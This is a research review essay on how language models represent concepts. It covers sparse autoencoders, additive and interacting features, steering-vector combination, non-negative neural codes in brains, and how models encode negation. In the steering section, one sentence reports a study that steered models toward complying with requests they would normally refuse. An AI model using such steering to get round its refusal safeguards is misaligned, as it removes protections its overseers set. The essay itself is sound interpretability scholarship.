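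A sum can also represent a ring. The ring lies in a plane, so if it is centred on zero, two atoms with signed coefficients can reach every point on it, and three are enough if the coefficients must be non-negative. A sparse autoencoder could reserve such a group of atoms for the days and use it for every day, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture. It can also tile the ring, using different atoms for different stretches. In the messiest kind of tiling, which they call dilution, many atoms overlap and no small group accounts for the ring.

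They first trained TopK autoencoders on artificial mixtures of 48 known shapes. With 512 atoms, the autoencoders captured the shapes best with about four active latents, and allowing many more diluted the shapes. They then trained five types of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B, and all five diluted the shapes. Rebuilding a shape took far more latents than the shape had dimensions. On the curve of years, some latents tracked the last digit, becoming active every ten years, and others tracked the decade.

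Someone who interprets these latents one at a time would see narrow detectors and no curve. Bhalla and colleagues think this also explains why steering with a single latent is often unreliable, since pushing along one atom moves the activation off the curve. They could recover some of the shapes afterwards by grouping latents that tended to be active together or to exclude each other, but they could not find these groups from the angles between atoms. The method recovered shapes for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as one nobody had looked for, which represents how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

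### Factual recall as a sum of evidence

The additive view has its own detailed account of how models recall facts. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied how Pythia-2.8B completes prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". The logits are a nearly linear function of the final residual stream, so researchers can calculate how much each component adds to the logit of each possible next word. Chughtai and colleagues did this for attention heads, the parallel units in each attention layer, and split each head's contribution by the tokens it attended to.

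They found four mechanisms:

- Subject heads read "Colosseum" and raise words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads read "country of" and raise many countries, largely regardless of the subject.
- Mixed heads do both.
- The MLPs at the last token also raise many countries.

Suppose the first kind of head adds 3 to "Italy" and "Rome", and the second adds 2 to "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then has the highest total, 5, although each kind raises another word just as much. The heads also make the mistakes this account predicts. For example, on a prompt about which country Michael Jordan is from, a subject head still raises "basketball".

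Chughtai and colleagues use a toy example to show how adding separate contributions can detect a combination of properties. To decide whether a number is divisible by 6, the procedure starts at −1.5, adds 1 if the number is even, adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and answers yes if the total is positive. The totals for 6, 4, 9 and 5 are 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The formula gives an interaction of 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0 for the totals, but 1 for the answers, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The cut-off creates the interaction from a purely additive total, so an interaction in a model's behaviour does not show that the model stores one.

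The evidence from Chughtai and colleagues is limited, partly because they used a small set of handwritten prompts. Their definition of "additive" requires several different components to raise the model's score for the correct answer and overlap on it, which is a weaker condition than zero interaction. Component outputs always sum in the residual stream, so the relevant question is whether each head works independently of the information the others use. They found that the relation sometimes affects where subject heads attend, and they report preliminary signs that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), however, still lists additively combining mechanisms among the established findings.

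*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) comes closest to a factorial test of this view. It uses prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the correct answer, Real Madrid or Juventus, depends on the year. Information about the year can reach the last token directly or through the tokens of the name. Niwa and colleagues blocked one route, the other, both or neither, and measured the correct answer's lead over the answer for another year. By this measure, the routes interact very little. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the gains from opening each route alone summed to within 5% of the gain from opening both, and the differences were not statistically significant. In the fourth model, the sum fell 7% short, a statistically significant difference.

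But the two routes carry the same concept, the year. The same study suggests that the year and the person do not add. If they did, "2010" would change the representation of every person or team by the same vector. Niwa and colleagues estimated that shared vector from other subjects, and it recovered at most about a quarter of the effect of the true change, so most of what the year does to Ronaldo's representation is specific to Ronaldo. The direct route is itself non-linear, even though its result adds to that of the other route. When the researchers copied the signal for a different year to the last token, the answer shifted by 37% to 49% of the full difference, but by 1% or less if they froze the MLPs there.

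### An atom for every combination

Someone who defends sums can also account for any interaction by adding an atom for the combination, like the "Starbucks" atom described earlier. For the gated pair, an extra atom that contributes 4 brings the total to 2 + 3 + 4 = 9.

Giving each combination of concepts its own atom requires a very large dictionary. A set of 1,000 concepts has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. A dictionary of 131,072 atoms could hold all the pairs of only about 500 concepts.

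Most combinations don't need their own atom, though. Few texts mention both tax law and gymnastics, and when one does, the pair probably has no meaning beyond its parts. PolySAE gives a rough idea of how many combinations matter. Of about 50 million pairs of its most active latents, 292,361 (0.6%) had a product term of more than negligible strength. That is still 18 times the number of latents. Separate atoms also can't cover combinations that were absent from the training data, whereas shared product terms give every pair a prediction, which may be wrong.

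### Adding several steering vectors

If concepts add, adding several steering vectors should change several behaviours at once. Studies from 2026 disagree on how well this works. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) review earlier attempts in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*. Summing several vectors into one mostly failed, but adding each at a different layer worked in a small test. Kang and colleagues steered four models toward another language, toward shorter answers, and toward complying with requests they would normally refuse. Pairs of these vectors worked when each was added at its best layer, and all three together partly worked. The vectors were nearly at right angles, and combinations became less reliable as the angle between them shrank.

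In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) got worse results with vectors for writing styles, such as a formal tone or rhetorical questions. When they applied two at once, the scores for the two styles fell by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and the method of combining. When they applied four, most methods produced no sign of the requested styles. Some methods average the vectors, which halves the strength of each in a pair and explains part of the drop without any interaction. But scores also fell by 19 and 27 points in the two models when each vector kept its full strength and had its own layer. Many of those texts were partly incoherent, so the combined steering may have been too strong. Two styles are also harder to fit into the same sentences than language and length are, which may be why Kang and colleagues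 had more success.

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested all 171 pairs of 19 character traits in Qwen3-8B, with both vectors at the highest strength. They called a pair destructive if each trait scored more than 20 points lower than it did with its own vector alone. Some pairs of traits that the model rarely shows by default were destructive, but no pair that included a trait it does show by default was.

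When adding a second vector lowers the score for the first vector's trait, the drop shows an interaction only if it differs from the drop the second vector causes on its own. If a "somber" vector alone lowers the score for humour by 20 points, then adding it to a "humour" vector should also lower that score by 20 points if the effects simply add.

The most favourable report, *PERSONA* (2026), shows how much the missing conditions can matter. With an "outgoing" vector fixed at strength 1, varying a "compassionate" vector from −1 to 2 changed the score for extraversion by at most 1.2 points, and the report concludes that the vectors are independent. That experiment had no condition without the outgoing vector, but another one in the same work supplies the scores for compassion alone. These are the agreeableness scores:

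| Compassionate vector | Outgoing vector off | Outgoing vector on |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 71.8 | 85.3 |
| 0 | 90.8 | 91.0 |
| 1 | 95.9 | 96.2 |

For adding compassion, the interaction is 96.2 − 91.0 − 95.9 + 90.8 = 0.1. For subtracting it, the interaction is 85.3 − 91.0 − 71.8 + 90.8 = 13.3, because the outgoing vector prevents most of the loss. The comparison is rough because the two experiments ran separately, and the scores for adding compassion are close to the maximum of 100, which could hide an interaction. Still, vectors that barely affect each other's traits are not necessarily additive.

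### Tests that would separate the two views

A decisive experiment would test many pairs of concepts under all four conditions. It would measure the interaction in the activations and logits as well as in behaviour, because a cut-off or a maximum score can create an interaction in behavioural results. It would also need a lot of data. If each of the four averages has a standard error of 1, the interaction has a standard error of 2, so even the gated pair's interaction of 4 would barely stand out from noise. Randomly relabelling the texts would show how large an interaction can arise by chance. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) describes a related check for steering, which extracts one direction for a combination of traits and measures how much of that direction the single-trait directions explain.

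To show a real interaction, product terms would have to outperform a wider dictionary without them. For GPT-2 Small, the parameters that PolySAE uses for products could instead provide about 450 more ordinary latents, so adding that many makes a fair comparison by parameter count. This comparison doesn't address the objection that a dictionary could have an atom for every combination. Koromilas and colleagues found that PolySAE stayed ahead at every dictionary width from about 2,000 to 16,000 latents, but atoms for all its non-negligible pairs would take about 300,000. The most informative test would use combinations held out of training. If product terms learned from other pairs predict the interaction of a new pair, and a plain sum of the same size does not, the network has a general way of combining concepts that no list of atoms describes.

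## Do non-negative codes reflect the world or the neuron? Evidence from brains

A neuron's firing rate is a number of spikes per second, so it can't fall below zero. Lee and Seung cited this limit in support of representations whose parts only add. If brains represent concepts in non-negative amounts, artificial networks might do so too. But the limit on firing rates extends to concepts only if a silent neuron means that the concept is absent. A neuron that fires 20 times a second at rest can slow to 5 or speed up to 35, so its rate can represent both negative and positive amounts.

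### Why a floor and a cost would give each neuron one variable

Some neurons respond to a single variable that people can name, such as an animal's position, although a population could represent the same information with neurons that each respond to a mixture of variables. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) explains this by the combination of two constraints: firing rates can't be negative, and firing uses energy.

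In the model, each neuron's rate is a weighted sum of several independent variables plus a constant baseline. Each variable averages zero and ranges from −a to a. Energy use is the mean squared rate, summed over all neurons. The model also fixes the total variance of the rates, because otherwise the neurons would use the least energy by not firing at all.

The mean square of a neuron's firing rate equals its variance plus the square of its baseline, so when total variance is fixed, codes can differ in total mean square only through their baselines. Each baseline must be high enough to keep the rate from going negative. If a neuron has weights of 0.8 and −0.6 on two variables that each range from −a to a, the weighted sum can fall to −0.8a − 0.6a. The neuron therefore needs a baseline of 1.4a, which adds 1.96a² to its mean square. A neuron with a weight of 1 on a single variable has the same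 variance but needs a baseline of only a, which adds a². Mixing nearly doubles the baseline's contribution, and Whittington and colleagues prove that in the codes with the lowest total mean square, every neuron carries at most one variable. If rates could go negative, no neuron would need a baseline, and mixed codes would have no higher mean square than pure ones.

They also trained small linear networks on mixtures of six independent variables. The hidden neurons specialised only when training required non-negative activity and penalised both activity and weights. Sparsity constraints did not have this effect. This is better evidence that a sign constraint matters than anything from language-model dictionaries, where sparsity accounted for most of the effect.

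However, the variables in this theory are signed. A specialised neuron fires above its baseline for one end of its variable and below it for the other. The theory explains why neurons line up with variables, but it gives no reason to think that the variables are non-negative.

According to a later correction, the version of the theorem for networks that receive only mixtures of the variables holds only if each firing rate is a linear function of those variables. Whittington and colleagues give a counterexample with two variables, e₁ and e₂, each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Let u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2. One neuron fires in proportion to u when u is positive, a second fires in proportion to −u when u is negative, and two more do the same for v. All four neurons mix e₁ and e₂, yet this code has an energy of 2/3, the lowest possible for a non-negative code with read-out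 weights of that strength. The best linear code with equally strong weights has an energy of 4/3.

Four neurons that split e₁ and e₂ themselves in this way would also have an energy of 2/3, so minimising energy no longer favours one variable per neuron. In this example, it favours sign splitting.

### Which variables share a neuron

Variables in the world are seldom independent. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) show in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* that an efficient code can still represent them with separate neurons. Whether it does depends mainly on whether one variable keeps its full range whatever value the other takes. If every combination of their extreme values occurs, however rarely, the most energy-efficient linear code gives each variable its own neurons.

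The reason is again the baseline. Suppose that s₁ and s₂ both range from −1 to 1. This table gives the mean squared rate, with the lowest baseline that avoids negative rates:

| Which values occur | One neuron for s₁ + s₂ | One neuron for s₁ − s₂ | Two neurons, one per variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at ±1, all four combinations equally often | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Both at ±1, with equal values 80% of the time | 7.2 | 4.8 | 4 |
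| One at ±1 and the other at 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In the second row, the variables are strongly correlated, but sometimes both equal −1. A neuron for their sum therefore needs a baseline of 2, and separate neurons are more efficient. In the third row, the two are never extreme together. Their sum never falls below −1, so the neuron needs a baseline of only 1, and mixing the variables is more efficient.

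The general condition is less strict than requiring all four corners, so a data set can lack a small piece of a corner and still favour separate neurons. The condition also depends on correlations. In one test by Dorrell and colleagues, removing a single data point changed the best code from separate to mixed. This sensitivity comes partly from requiring perfect reconstruction. When they allowed some error, very rare points no longer affected the best code.

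The pattern also appeared in networks that the theorem doesn't cover. One ReLU network took an image with a single lit pixel and output the pixel's region and its position within that region. When the training data lacked the corner combinations, the hidden neurons mixed the two variables. Correlations that kept the corners caused less mixing, even when the variables were equally dependent by a statistical measure.

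Dorrell and colleagues then applied the idea to two experiments on the entorhinal cortex, a brain area whose "grid cells" fire at regularly spaced locations as a rodent moves around. In 2019, Boccara and colleagues found that grid patterns warped toward rewarded places, so the cells mixed position with reward. The same year, Butler and colleagues found that rewards rotated the patterns but left them purely spatial. Reward and position were correlated in both experiments, so independence can't explain the difference. But Boccara and colleagues kept the possible reward sites fixed for a whole day, which ruled out some combinations of position and reward. Butler and colleagues alternated between specific rewarded locations and randomly scattered rewards, so every combination could occur.

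In a simulation of this contrast, networks output their own position and their displacement from a reward. Their neurons encoded the two variables separately when some rooms had random rewards, and mixed them once all rooms had fixed rewards. The account fits both experiments, but only after the fact, and Dorrell and colleagues say it still needs experimental tests. They also warn that a neuron can look mixed when it actually encodes a single unmeasured variable that is correlated with the measured ones.

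The entorhinal results are evidence about when variables share a neuron. They don't show whether position or reward has a natural zero, or whether either can be negative.

### Two channels for one signed signal

ON and OFF cells are the clearest case of a non-negative code carrying a signed quantity. ON cells fire when a stimulus increases, and OFF cells fire when it decreases. According to *Functional diversity among sensory neurons from efficient coding principles*, this split occurs in the vision of vertebrates and invertebrates and in the sensing of temperature and chemicals. No cell has a negative firing rate, but subtracting the OFF rate from the ON rate recovers the signed change. NMF applied to such a population could well find "brighter" and "darker" as separate parts, although the cells together carry one quantity.

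The split saves energy. If a signal is spread evenly between −1 and 1, a single neuron needs a baseline rate of 1, and its mean squared rate is 1/3 + 1 = 4/3. An ON cell and an OFF cell that are both silent at zero have a combined mean squared rate of 1/3. This saving has to outweigh the resources that the second cell and its connections require.

Brains don't split every variable between two channels, and *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) attributes the difference to sparsity. In its model, the best code splits dense variables, such as those in the retina, but keeps the sparse variables typical of cortex in a single channel. For example, a feature that is absent 99% of the time and otherwise has a value of 1 needs no baseline. One neuron can represent it with a penalty of 0.01, and a second channel would not help. A similar rule determines when a non-negative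 dictionary needs opposite latents.

A non-negative code reflects both the neuron and the world, because a neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero and the number of channels a variable needs depends on how its values are distributed. One-sided concepts are plausible for the sparse variables, but the limit on firing rates is not evidence for them.

ON and OFF channels don't always carry two halves of the same quantity. *Birds multiplex spectral and temporal visual information via retinal On- and Off-channels* reports that many channels in the chick's retina respond to both increases and decreases in light. Among the rest, the OFF channels are fast and insensitive to colour, while the ON channels are slow and sensitive to it. Two channels may therefore respond to light in opposite ways without belonging to one axis, and the same is true of opposite atoms in a dictionary.

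### Neurons with a preferred and a suppressing feature

Some neurons in visual cortex use the other solution, a raised baseline. Researchers recorded 453 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 394 in V4, a later area, while macaques looked at thousands of natural images. Finding what each neuron responds to least as well as most required far more images than a monkey can view, so they trained deep networks to predict the neurons' responses and ran them on 1.2 million images. They kept the 443 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons whose average responses to new images the models predicted reasonably well (a correlation above 0.4).

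Some of these neurons behaved like classical feature detectors, firing strongly for a few images and otherwise staying near their resting rate, measured while the monkey saw a grey screen. But 315 of the V1 neurons and 168 of the V4 neurons had more balanced responses, with some images raising their firing and others lowering it. These neurons also tended to have higher resting rates. Neurons varied continuously between these two groups, so the boundary was chosen for convenience.

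For the balanced neurons, the least activating images resembled each other as much as the most activating ones did. A V4 neuron might fire most for one kind of texture or contour and least for another. To test whether both kinds of image help predict a neuron's response, the researchers scored each image by its similarity to the neuron's most and least activating images. In V4, these two scores explained 23% of the variance in the balanced neurons' predicted responses, compared with 13% for the sparse neurons. When random images replaced both reference images, the scores explained only 4% for the balanced neurons. Replacing only the least activating image also made the predictions worse for the balanced neurons, but hardly changed them for the sparse ones.

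Most of this evidence consists of predicted responses, and each area's data came from only two monkeys. But the recordings support the central finding. A balanced neuron generally fired below its resting rate in response to the test image that the models predicted would activate it least. Neurons in three visual areas of mice showed the same overall pattern.

These neurons support only part of the view that concepts are axes. Their firing rates carry information both above and below a baseline, so reading only the increases would miss half of what they respond to. But judging by eye, the researchers saw no consistent opposition between the feature that raises a neuron's rate and the one that lowers it, such as horizontal against vertical edges. In the audit by Wieciech and colleagues, the two ends of most signed latents were similarly unrelated.

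The features that excited one neuron also often suppressed others. In a decomposition, the atom for such a feature has positive entries for some neurons and negative entries for others. This is evidence against requiring non-negative atoms, at least when zero represents the resting rate, but not against requiring non-negative coefficients, since semi-NMF combines non-negative coefficients with atoms of mixed sign.

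### Non-negative parts in brain scans

In *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex*, van Dyck, Hebart and Dobs (2026) applied NMF directly to human brain activity, using scans of four people who had each viewed 10,000 photographs. They studied three areas known for responding to faces, bodies and scenes. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, so the activation vector here is a list of voxel responses to one image. They used a Bayesian version of NMF, which treats the coefficients and atoms as uncertain and favours small values for both.

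Eight components in the face area, 20 in the body area and 10 in the scene area were consistent across the four people. These explained 33%, 39% and 29% of the variance, respectively. Most were easy to label from the images with the highest coefficients. The face area had components for faces, animals and bodies, but also for food and text. Even the voxels with the strongest preference for one category responded to several components.

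The method needs non-negative data, but van Dyck and colleagues had measured each voxel's responses relative to its own average, so responses below the average were negative. They subtracted the lowest response in the area's training data from every value and set any test values that were still negative to zero. A zero in the shifted data thus corresponds to the lowest response of any voxel to any training image, and an average response has a large positive value.

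This shift changes what the parts mean. Nearly every entry in the table is now well above zero, and Donoho and Stodden showed that non-negativity leaves room for other atoms in a case close to this one. The consistency of the components must therefore depend a good deal on other things, such as the preference for small values and the selection of components that recurred across 100 runs and all four people. The components also have to add up to the constant that the shift introduced, which may be partly why their response profiles were all similar at first, with average cosine similarities above 0.64. The similarities dropped to around zero or below when van Dyck and colleagues removed the shared part.

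Van Dyck and colleagues did not compare the result with a signed factorization. They later predicted the original, unshifted voxel responses from the components and allowed negative weights. The new weights correlated with the old ones at 0.94, 0.89 and 0.89 in the three areas. This check allows negative entries in the atoms but keeps the coefficients non-negative, and it starts from components that the sign rules had already shaped, so it can't show what a method without those rules would have found. Van Dyck and colleagues say that their method is insensitive to inhibitory signals that may be informative.

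In *Finding Shared Decodable Concepts and their Negations in the Brain*, Efird, Zylberberg and colleagues (2024) report a signed analysis of scans from the same collection, which suggests what such signals could add. They trained a linear model to predict the photographs' CLIP vectors from the voxel responses of eight people. CLIP is a network trained on images and captions. The linear model gives each voxel a direction in CLIP's space. A response above baseline moves the predicted vector along that direction, and a response below baseline moves it the opposite way. Efird and colleagues then grouped voxels with similar directions across people and looked at the images at both ends of each group's average direction.

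One group had faces at its positive end and people with hidden faces at its negative end, which indicates that the direction separates visible faces from the mere presence of a person. The positive images alone would not have shown this, because they also contain people. For another group, in early visual cortex, the two ends appeared to be vertical and horizontal structure, which are true opposites.

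But Efird and colleagues also measured responses relative to an average, so a negative value may only mean that an area responded less than usual, not that the image suppressed its neurons below their resting rate. Their method differs from NMF in much more than its treatment of sign. A direct test would factorize the same responses with and without the sign constraints, using the same number of components, and compare how well each version predicts responses to new images and how consistently its components recur across people.

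### What carries over to artificial networks

Dorrell and colleagues name ReLU and weight decay (a penalty on large weights during training) as common machine learning counterparts of the biological constraints. Units in a ReLU layer may therefore each come to represent a single variable for the reasons the theory gives, although ordinary training rarely penalises activity itself.

Values in a language model's residual stream can be negative, so the stream can represent a signed quantity without a raised baseline or a second channel. It therefore lacks the penalty for mixing variables in a neuron, and non-negative firing rates are no reason to expect one-sided features there.

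The sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream does have a floor at zero, and training it for sparsity penalizes activity. It therefore faces much the same constraints as the neurons in these theories. When it represents one quantity with two opposite latents, as the retina does with ON and OFF cells, the split reflects the autoencoder's constraints more than the language model. Support for one-sided features in the model itself has to come from elsewhere. The storage argument from toy models is one candidate, because it requires a ReLU where the network reads a feature but no floor where it stores one.

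## How language models represent "not"

Firing rates leave open whether concepts in a language model can take negative amounts. Negation is a more direct test, because "not" seems to call for exactly such an amount. Suppose a model stores "gas" along a direction g. When a text mentions "a material that is not a gas", the model could do at least four things, and each would leave a different activation vector:

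| Reading | What the activation holds | Amount of g | Change made by "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | −g | negative | −2g |
| Suppression | little or no g, because a later component has lowered it | rises, then falls toward zero | at most −g |
| Construction | a new vector for "solid or liquid" | depends on the new vector | the new vector minus g |
| Marking | g + n, where n is a separate "not" feature | unchanged | n |

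Marking is the only one of the four readings in which "not" makes the same change to every concept. Under the other three, the change from "gas" to "not gas" should differ from the change from "Asia" to "not Asia". All four can also occur together, at different layers or tokens.

The view that concepts are parts fits marking best, because a non-negative code can contain both "gas" and "not". Such a code can also represent the results of suppression and construction, as a smaller amount of "gas" and a positive amount of "solid" respectively, but it cannot represent −g. The view that concepts are axes predicts reversal, at least for concepts with two ends, such as hot and cold. If concepts interact, we would expect construction, because the effect of "not" then depends on the word it modifies.

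Even for hot and cold, "not" may not fully reverse the meaning, since lukewarm water is not hot either. *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives* (Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues, 2024) examines how people understand phrases such as "not hot". As *"Not" in the brain and behavior* (Coopmans, Mai and Martin, 2024) summarizes the result, people first interpret a negated adjective as if it were affirmative, then move toward the opposite meaning but never quite reach it.

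### Completing a sentence that contains "not"

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for suppression and construction in language models. Earlier work had found attention heads that make the tokens they attend to less likely as output, which made suppression the more likely mechanism. The paper uses 162 questions in four formats each, for a total of 648 pairs of prompts. In one pair, the affirmative prompt is "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a", and the right answer is "frog". The negated prompt replaces "indeed" with "not", and the right answer is "dog".

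In six models of about 7 billion parameters, "not" shifted the logits toward the negated prompt's right answer in 95–98% of pairs of affirmative and negated prompts, but often not far enough for the model to get it right. The right answer had a higher logit than the wrong one on 92–97% of affirmative prompts but only 45–58% of negated ones, where guessing would give 50%. For example, if "frog" leads "dog" by 5 after "indeed" and by 1 after "not", the model still gets the negated prompt wrong, even though "not" has moved the gap by 4 toward "dog".

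Zhou and colleagues traced much of the failure to attention in the later layers. They blocked attention at the last token of the prompt, so that it could attend only to itself and the first token, which has no content. These two positions already receive 64–80% of the last token's attention, which limits how much the block disturbs the model. Blocking every attention layer from a certain point onward raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral 7B, leaving about a third of the answers wrong. The blocked layers had apparently been making words associated with "amphibian" more likely whether or not "not" came before it. Both gains use the starting layer that worked best on these same prompts, so they somewhat overstate the effect.

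They then followed the negation through the network, starting at the word "amphibian", where they compared the activation vectors from the two prompts of each pair. By layer 4, a single direction separated negated from affirmative prompts almost perfectly, so early attention marks the word as negated by copying "not" onto it. Zhou and colleagues think it plausible that the vector at this point is a plain sum of "not" and "amphibian", but they point out that such a sum isn't enough to produce the right answer, because "not" applies to any concept and favours no particular answer, while "amphibian" favours "frog".

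Blocking attention at the last token, a few layers at a time, helps locate where the model forms its answer. In Llama, accuracy dropped sharply when attention was blocked around layer 14. Replacing the attention outputs with those from the affirmative prompt pointed to the same part of the network.

Zhou and colleagues read the attention outputs with the *logit lens*, which multiplies an internal vector by the model's output weights to show which words it would raise or lower if it were the final vector. The outputs raised "solid" for "not a gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". Another language model then checked the ten words that each attention output raised most in layers 10 to 18. It found words related to "not Y" in at least one layer in more than 80% of the examples. Among the words that the outputs lowered most, it found words related to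 Y in just over 30% of the examples. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models both construct "not Y" and suppress Y, and that construction plays the larger part.

The gap between 80% and 30% probably overstates the difference. An example counts if just one of up to 90 candidate words fits, and many more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia". The 80% would be easier to interpret next to the rate for the affirmative prompts. The count also misses components that only stop raising Asian words, since this wouldn't put those words among the ten lowest. Reversal still fits the counts poorly, because reversing an axis from ocean to inland would lower the ocean words as often as it raised "inland".

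A public sparse autoencoder for Llama contained some of the constructed meanings. One latent promoted "metal" and "silver" for materials that are not gases, and another promoted "Windows" and ".exe" for operating systems that are not open source. Both are ordinary atoms with positive coefficients, so a non-negative dictionary can represent the result of a negation without showing that "not" contributed to it. But Zhou and colleagues found such latents for only 8 of about 20 prompts. For the others, the latents were uninterpretable or the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct the relevant part of its input.

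Suppression is more prominent in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* by Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026). They asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?" After answering the first question correctly, eight models gave the same answer to the second in 37% to 71% of cases. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5, so recent commercial models have this problem too.

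One attention head in Gemma 3 12B normally helps to retrieve the answer by attending to words such as "Spain". When the model avoided the old answer, "not" reduced the share of this head's attention on those words from 36% to 9%. When the model repeated the old answer, the share fell only from 38% to 17%. The reduced attention suppresses "Madrid" by making the head add less of it, without subtracting anything. The effect of one head is small, but restoring five heads and 256 neurons to their values for the plain question undid 35% of the shift between the two answers.

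Some of those neurons promote a default member of the category, such as "Paris" for capitals, largely regardless of which answer the model has to avoid. The model thus seems to represent "a capital, probably Paris" rather than "a capital other than Madrid". As this account predicts, models repeated themselves more often when the default was also the answer to avoid.

The difference in emphasis may come from the tasks. "An animal that is not an amphibian" names the concept to exclude. In the question about Spain, the model has to retrieve "Madrid" on its own, so negation can work by weakening that retrieval.

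### A direction that adds and removes "not"

To translate "He is not happy with the price", a model has to preserve the "not", but it doesn't have to infer what he might feel instead. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026) studied negation in translation.

They used 150 pairs of short sentences in each of English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. The sentences in a pair differ only in negation, like "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". Difference-in-means on these pairs gives a negation direction pointing from affirmative to negated sentences. While a model translated new sentences, they added or subtracted a multiple of this direction at every token of the source sentence. They counted an attempt as successful only if the translation gained or lost its negation as intended, stayed in the right language and kept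 the rest of the content.

For three of the six models, they also repeated the experiment with the atom of a single latent from a public sparse autoencoder. These are the success rates for English sentences, in percent:

| Model | Direction, adding "not" | Direction, removing it | One latent, adding "not" | One latent, removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 98 | 88 | 96 | 91 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98 | 93 | 97 | 95 |
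| Llama-3.1-8B | 95 | 91 | 84 | 91 |

Across six models and four languages, the direction added negation in 60–99% of sentences and removed it in 75–100%. Random directions of the same length typically added no negation and removed it from at most 8% of sentences. The direction extracted from English sentences also worked in the other languages, though in one case it added negation only 48% of the time.

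The direction represents more than the word "not". In 44 cases, a model translated a negated Chinese sentence using a word such as "unwilling". Subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68% of these cases.

The single latents come from ordinary, non-negative autoencoders, but they are limited evidence for non-negative features because of how Nguyen and colleagues chose them. They ranked latents by how much more active each was on negated sentences than on affirmative ones. A latent for affirmation would have come last in this ranking, so the search couldn't show whether the autoencoders represent polarity (whether a sentence is affirmative or negated) with a latent for negation alone or with one for affirmation too.

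Removing a negation also goes beyond what the autoencoder allows. Nguyen and colleagues subtracted the latent's atom at every token of the sentence. In Gemma, this latent is active mainly on the negating words, so at most tokens the subtraction left a negative amount of the atom, which the autoencoder cannot produce. Subtracting the average direction also overshoots. If affirmative sentences average 0 along this direction and negated sentences average 1, subtracting it once would bring the average negated sentence to 0, the affirmative average. Nguyen and colleagues subtracted it two, four or six times, which leaves −1, −3 or −5.

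Setting the latent to exactly zero would be more informative. If that removes the negation, the model may represent an affirmative sentence as one without a "not" feature. If the latent must be set below zero to remove the negation, the model may represent polarity as an axis with an affirmative end, although the negative value could also be compensating for traces of the negation along other directions.

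### Why reversing polarity does not reverse the concept

Zhou and colleagues found that models build new content for "not gas", while Nguyen and colleagues could switch negation on and off with one vector. These findings are compatible. Suppose the activation vector at the word "gas" has one coordinate for gas and another for polarity, which is −1 in affirmative sentences and 1 in negated ones. "Gas" is then (1,−1) and "not gas" is (1,1). Adding or subtracting (0,2) switches between them, so polarity behaves as a signed axis. Reversing the whole vector for "gas" would instead give (−1,1), which differs from "not gas" because negation changes the sign of the polarity and leaves the amount of gas alone. If polarity runs from 0 to 1, with no negative side, negation still changes only the polarity coordinate.

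A later component can turn the negated concept into an alternative, using the same kind of gate as in the "Starbucks" example. It could write "solid" in the amount ReLU(gas + polarity − 1). With values given as (gas, polarity), this amount is 1 for (1,1), where "gas" is negated. It is 0 for (1,−1), where "gas" is not negated, and for (0,1), where the sentence negates something else. "Not" and "gas" interact in this step, which a model needs to complete "a material that is not a gas is a" but doesn't need for translation.

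The layers are consistent with this order. In Llama 3.1 8B, Zhou and colleagues found the marker on the negated word by layer 4 and found that the new content reached the last token around layer 14. Nguyen and colleagues controlled polarity in the instruction-tuned version of that model using a latent in layer 13, which they applied to the words of the source sentence.

Measurements of the change that "not" makes also count against reversal. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examines the text vectors of models that match captions to images. Putting "not" before a concept changed its vector by 31% of the vector's length, whereas reversing the vector would have changed it by 200%. The changes for different concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. If each change consists of a shared part and an unrelated part specific to the concept, the shared part makes up about 62% of its squared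 length. By this estimate, most of the change that "not" makes in these models is marking.

*SpaceVLM* (2025) goes further and argues that no single vector in such a space can separate images without a cat from images with one. This seems too strong. If the cat images form one compact group, the reversed vector for "cat" separates them from the rest, given a suitable threshold. But the reversed vector scores images higher the less they resemble a cat, so it would score a photograph of a bridge above one of a dog, even though both are equally "not a cat".

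A shared change doesn't always control the answer. Yoon and colleagues found that the changes at the last prompt token in Gemma 3 12B had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 with their mean. Subtracting this mean once restored the original answer in 42% of cases, compared with 5% without the edit. The same edit restored it in only 12% of cases in Qwen3.5 9B and made no difference in Llama 3.1 8B at the layer they reported. Nguyen and colleagues had much more success with a model from the Qwen family and with Llama, but they edited every token of the source sentence, used larger multiples and needed only the polarity to change.

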